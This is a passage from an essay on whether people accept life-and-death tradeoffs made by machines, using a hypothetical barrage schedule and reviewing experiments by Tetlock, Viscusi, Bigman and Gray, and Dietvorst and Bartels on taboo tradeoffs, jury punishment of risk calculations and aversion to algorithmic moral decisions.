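A model whose λ matched the public's average might still not be weighing builders against farmers. Wasson and colleagues, crediting Haas and colleagues, distinguish *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

Two models could both recommend the barrage's faster schedule, one because it adds up the deaths and the other because people who write about climate change usually want clean power soon. Their answers agree as long as the barrage has to close on a fixed date. But if the barrage could run longer at the end of its life and make up the whole benefit of the lost months, only the first model would switch to the slower schedule. Comparing the models' answers with average human answers would not reveal this difference unless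 the comparison included a case like this, and a typical survey mostly uses cases that people have already written about.

Consistency doesn't prove competence either. A program that ranked harms alphabetically would never produce a circular ranking, so it would pass Wasson and colleagues' test perfectly. They treat a consistent ranking as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of weighing they have in mind. GPT-4o's exchange rates illustrate the same point, since a model can rank lives by nationality quite consistently.

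Someone might reply that consistently good choices are enough. Patients would rather have a matching program that reliably finds ten transplants than one that reasons more carefully but finds nine. If a model chose well in every case, including strange ones, and its choices changed when the deaths changed but not when only the labels did, it is hard to see what a builder would gain by also giving it the right reasons. People who think a decision-maker must act for the right reasons would still object, but their objection would no longer be about how many people die.

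I think this reply is right about what a company should test for, but its standard requires much more than agreement with the public. The models in these experiments often choose inconsistently when somebody swaps two options, and somebody still has to say which choices are good. Reasons matter in practice because they help us predict what a model will do in an untried case. Kidney programs make similar decisions many times, so a hospital can check a long record before relying on one. Builders usually work on only one barrage, and a company that gets its schedule wrong can't run it again.

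## Do people accept life-and-death tradeoffs made by machines?

Even if a company found a model that weighed deaths consistently and for good reasons, the public might still reject the model's schedule for the barrage. Some people would object to trading builders' lives against anybody else's, whoever made the decision. Others would accept the trade but want a person to make it, and some would accept a machine making it as long as it did more than add up deaths. The company needs to know which objection it faces, because putting a human manager in charge would satisfy people who object to machines deciding but not people who object to the trade itself.

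### A million dollars for Johnny

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies *sacred values*, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. A *taboo tradeoff* is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a life and money. A *tragic tradeoff* is between two sacred values, such as one child's life and another's.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, a director at a large hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save five-year-old Johnny, or on better equipment and higher salaries. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and he must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old who is just as ill. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and takes a long time. Readers judged him on several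 scales, which the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| What Robert chose | Outrage after a slow, difficult decision | Outrage after a quick, easy decision |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| The other child over Johnny | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Johnny over the other child | 3.05 | 4.43 |

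Readers were angriest when Robert thought hard and then kept the money. Even when he saved Johnny, thinking hard first more than doubled their outrage. Tetlock and colleagues argue that merely making some comparisons is a kind of betrayal, as when someone works out the cash value of a friendship. When Robert had to choose between two children, readers were less angry if he thought for a long time, whichever child he saved.

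Choosing between the barrage's schedules is a tragic tradeoff, because people die either way. Deciding whether to pay for safer scaffolding is a taboo tradeoff, because it weighs lives against money. Britain's ALARP test, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", calls for the same weighing that made readers angry with Robert.

An optimiser could offend people in both cases. It needs an explicit price or limit to decide about the scaffolding, and it settles the schedule in seconds, although people seem to want long and painful thought. This is only a guess based on an experiment about a human director. The story in that experiment also always paired speed with ease, so we can't tell whether readers objected to the speed or the ease.

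Which trades people consider taboo depends partly on their politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Their outrage at these trades averaged 4.48, compared with 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food or a lawyer's services. The libertarians showed little outrage, but there were only 12 of them.

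Outrage can also fade when somebody describes the choice differently. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Robert could say that the new equipment would save other children. Psychologists have also found that people strongly prefer to cause no harm, but become much more willing to accept extra harm for extra benefit once some harm is unavoidable. The barrage's manager can truthfully say that the slower schedule would lead to about 113 deaths. A company that skimped on scaffolding to raise its profits could say something similar, and people might accept that too.

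### The company that did the sum

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned the people inside. According to the victims' lawyers, moving the fuel tank would have prevented the danger for $8.59 a car. An internal memo had put the benefit of preventing such fires at about $2.20 a car. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told Reuters.

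The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that juries were punishing companies for making the calculation, as well as for the decisions they based on it. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), he asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge a carmaker after a fatal accident. In the main versions of the story, the company had chosen not to make a $40 million change to the car's electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million each. A sequel with 206 people tested two more versions. His *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) summarises the results.

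| What the company did before leaving the design alone | People who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no calculation | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the compensation a court had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, as the government then did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Ignored a calculation by a staff engineer | 89% | $3 million |
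| Calculated, and explained how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors started from its $3 million value of a statistical life (VSL) and felt they had to go higher to make the company take safety more seriously. If he is right, a company that raises its VSL to protect its customers better could face larger awards.

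The versions also differed in what the company knew. The carmaker that made no calculation believed the risk wasn't significant, while one that had compared costs with lives presumably expected people to die. Jurors may reasonably punish a company more for going ahead when it expects deaths. This could explain why even the ignored calculation raised the median award to $3 million, but not the jump from $3.5 million to $10 million, because both of those companies had made the calculation.

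In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun accepts Viscusi's results but doubts that hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was more predictable once it has happened, can explain them. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, and Viscusi gave no evidence that people who read about a calculation thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun thinks the results may partly reflect a clash between the values behind risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice. He adds that experiments like this can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors hear arguments and deliberate.

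Judges may assess risk better than jurors. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk. But Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises related work by Viscusi and Reid Hastie. According to MacCoun, Lempert concludes that their data show roughly equal hindsight bias in judges and jurors once he allows for differences in how they tested each group.

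By Viscusi's reckoning, the jurors in the Malibu case were also right that General Motors had set too low a value on life. Economists at the time estimated the VSL at about $7 million, thirty-five times the memo's figure. At that value, the benefit of moving the tank rises from about $2.20 to $77 a car, far more than the $8.59 cost. A VSL of $7 million would also have justified the change in Viscusi's experiment, which cost $4 million per life saved, so his carmaker's analysis was sound only by the government's lower standard.

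Punishing companies for calculating safety tradeoffs gives them a reason not to do it. When General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 for a faulty ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths, its internal investigation mentioned no economic study of safety. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi thinks this culture was probably a response to earlier verdicts. That is plausible, though ordinary bad management could also explain it.

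The barrage company would be similarly exposed, because its optimiser's files would show that it expected 1.6 builders to die and rejected a schedule that would have halved that number. British courts seldom use juries in injury claims, but a jury would hear a prosecution for corporate manslaughter. Viscusi proposes that American companies get legal protection for analyses that use the government's methods and its VSL. A company could cite its analysis in its own defence, but the victims' lawyers couldn't introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if it ignored a safety measure that the analysis recommended. The proposal would remove one reason for companies to avoid analysing risks, but it would also let them decide whether a jury saw some of the most important evidence.

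### Doctor Jones and HealthComp

Tetlock's Robert and Viscusi's carmaker were human deciders, so people's reactions to them can't show whether people would react differently to a machine. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray compared reactions to human and machine deciders. Most of their nine studies had about 240 participants each, from the United States and Canada. Participants read about either a human or a computer making a serious decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decider to make it. The last column gives the effect size, which is the gap between the human and computer ratings divided by the typical spread of people's answers. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large.

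| Decision | Human | Machine | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

The surgery story helps to separate dislike of the machine from dislike of the decision. A boy hit by a car will probably never walk again unless he has an operation with a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. When the boy died, people disapproved somewhat even of a human doctor, who scored below the middle of the scale, and they disapproved more of a computer. A larger drone experiment, with 485 people, varied both the decider and the outcome. Replacing the officer with a computer lowered the average rating by 1.63 points,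 more than twice the difference between a bad outcome and a good one.

The original drone story described the officer as compassionate and the computer as lacking compassion, which could have produced the result. Bigman and Gray repeated it without those descriptions, and the effect was still 1.03. Participants saw the machines as less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, and statistically these differences accounted for much of the gap in acceptance. But giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions raised its rating only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

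A good record helped more, provided people could compare it with a human's. When Dr Jones and HealthComp both had success rates of 75%, only 7% of people chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and Dr Jones's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp and 28% chose the doctor, despite a failure rate five times as high. In a version where each person read about only the doctor or only the machine, the higher success rate made no clear difference, and an average doctor still scored slightly higher than an expert machine.

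That is discouraging for the barrage, because a program that has never scheduled one has no success rate to show. But people seem more willing to accept a computer in a job they know computers already do, and engineers have used software for decades. Bigman and Gray also didn't test decisions without moral importance, so some of their participants may have disliked computers making any decisions.

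### Objecting to the method

People may dislike a machine's decision because of how they think it decides. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, studied objections to *maximisation*, which means choosing whichever option does best on some measure. People thought algorithms were more likely than humans to decide this way. They also found maximisation more objectionable when a choice seemed morally important, so they were less tolerant of algorithms making those choices.

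In another of the studies, Dietvorst and Bartels tested this explanation by describing human employees who had been trained to maximise outcomes, and people objected to them too. A company that replaced its algorithm with a manager who followed the same formula might therefore gain less approval than it expected.

Dietvorst and Bartels suggest two reasons for the objection. Maximisation needs one goal for every case, but people's priorities often change with the details. It can also permit acts that people think are wrong, such as lying, if the outcome is good enough. A limit on each builder's risk partly addresses the second concern, because it forbids some plans no matter how many lives they would save.

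In an earlier study by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015), participants expected robots more than people to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed robots more for failing to do it. So people may prefer that a machine not make such decisions, but still expect it to save the most lives if it does. They could then blame a barrage program for either schedule, because one puts the builders at risk and the other lets more people die elsewhere.

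People also doubt moral advice from machines. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* explains that people expect AI to make more utilitarian choices, and trust it less when it does. Medical Economics reports that participants trusted both human and AI advisers more when they kept to moral rules, especially where the decision would directly harm someone.

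### When people prefer the AI's advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist.

Both results can be true, because a reader can admire an answer about a family quarrel without wanting its author to choose which patients live. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's surgery, four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. So 68 wanted the machine involved, but 96 wanted the doctor to make the final decision.

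How the machine gives its advice also matters. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that compared a warm chatbot with one that sounded competent. People generally trusted the warm chatbot more when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they thought the competent one had more moral understanding, particularly if it gave a utilitarian recommendation. Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests that people want clear explanations and a sense of accountability in such cases.

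That seems to conflict with the distrust of utilitarian advisers that Myers and Everett found. Perhaps people dislike a bare instruction to sacrifice somebody more than they dislike a careful argument for it. That would be another reason for the barrage's program to show both death tolls instead of naming the better option. Explanation seemed to help in Viscusi's experiment too, where a carmaker that defended its calculations faced the same median award as one that had made no calculations. But the share of people who wanted to punish it fell only from 85% to 76%. If about a hundred people read each version, chance could fairly easily produce a gap that size.

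### Giving a person the last word

Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bartels work, draws on their research to suggest that organisations consider giving a human the final say in decisions with clear moral consequences, because those decisions will then feel more acceptable. The responses of Bigman and Gray's 64 people support that advice, though making a decision feel more acceptable doesn't necessarily make it better.

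*Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023) shows how human review can fail. In its experiments, either a machine could correct a person's decisions or a person could correct a machine's. People whose job was to correct the machine took advantage of its bad decisions instead. A manager whose bonus depends on the opening date might likewise accept an unsafe schedule recommended by a program. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, by contrast, presumably wanted to get the right answer.

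*Algorithms as partners in crime* argues for letting the person decide and the machine correct her. On the barrage, the manager would draw up a schedule, and the program would warn her if the schedule broke the limit on builders' risk or caused climate deaths she had missed. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants would probably prefer this arrangement too, because a person stays in charge. The company would lose some of the benefit of searching thousands of plans, unless the program could also suggest changes.

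Letting people influence the system may also help. Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2016 that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues reported that helping to design the food charity's system made it seem fairer to participants. Neither result shows that helping to choose λ would make builders accept a schedule that raised their risk of death. They might be angrier if the company consulted them and then overruled them.

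### From questionnaires to building sites

In most of these experiments, researchers show people a single dramatic decision. Almost nobody reads a barrage's construction schedule, so the public would probably first hear about the optimiser after a builder had died, when reporters or lawyers found the calculation. Viscusi's study is closest to that situation, because its participants judged the company knowing that somebody had died.

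In the stories, the machine also tends to have complete control, whereas an engineer normally chooses a program's limits and signs its design. People would probably object less to such a program than they did to HealthComp. A language model that writes a safety limit into a regulation, which a tired official then approves, is closer to what they disliked.

A larger gap is that the participants had nothing at stake. Bigman and Gray cite work by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, who found that people want self-driving cars to save as many people as possible, but want a car they are riding in to protect them. Similarly, a member of the public might favour the faster schedule but reject it after taking a job on the site. None of these studies was about builders or farmers in Niger judging a delay that might kill them.

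A better experiment would describe the barrage itself. Half the participants would read that a manager chose the schedule, and half that a program did. Within each half, some would read that the manager or program had only minimised total deaths, and the others that it had also kept every builder's risk below a limit. The schedule would have to be the same in every version, so that people couldn't be reacting to a different outcome.

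If the manager scored higher than the program under both rules, people would be objecting to the machine. If the limit raised scores for both the manager and the program, people would be objecting to the method. Low scores in all four groups would suggest that people disliked the trade itself. Bigman and Gray calculated that they needed about 105 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this version would need about 420 people. The experiment would be most informative if many of them were builders.

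### When disapproval is evidence

People who disapprove of a tradeoff can be noticing something the calculation missed. The Malibu jurors felt that the company put too low a value on life, and on Viscusi's figures the value should have been thirty-five times higher. The barrage's builders might likewise object that nobody asked for their consent.

But people also disapprove for poor reasons. Viscusi's mock jurors gave a larger award against the company that put a higher value on life, which is hard to defend if they wanted companies to care more about safety. Another juror in the Malibu case complained that she had seen no evidence that the car was as safe as it could have been. No car could meet that standard, because its maker can always make it safer. And people who reject an expert machine when they judge it by itself often choose it when they see its record beside a doctor's.

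The public's dislike of maximisation is harder to dismiss because many philosophers share it. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a survey of 73 specialists in ethics in which only 27% endorsed utilitarian principles. This makes it unlikely that ordinary people object only because they haven't understood the arithmetic, though a survey of philosophers can't settle the question either.

A lack of outrage is also weak evidence that a decision is right. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, found that people were less outraged by gender discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible than when an employer was. A woman who is denied a job because of her sex is no better off if a program rejected her. If the same holds for safety, a company could attract less anger by letting a program impose an unfair risk on its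 builders, even though most people would have preferred a person to decide.

An objection should count for more if people still hold it once they are better informed. The company could show builders both schedules and the death tolls for each, tell them who set the limits, and ask again. Some might drop their objection when they learned how many people a delay would kill. Others might say that the company could afford safer scaffolding and was sacrificing builders' lives to meet its deadline. That would be a reason to check the budget, even if most of the public approved of the schedule.
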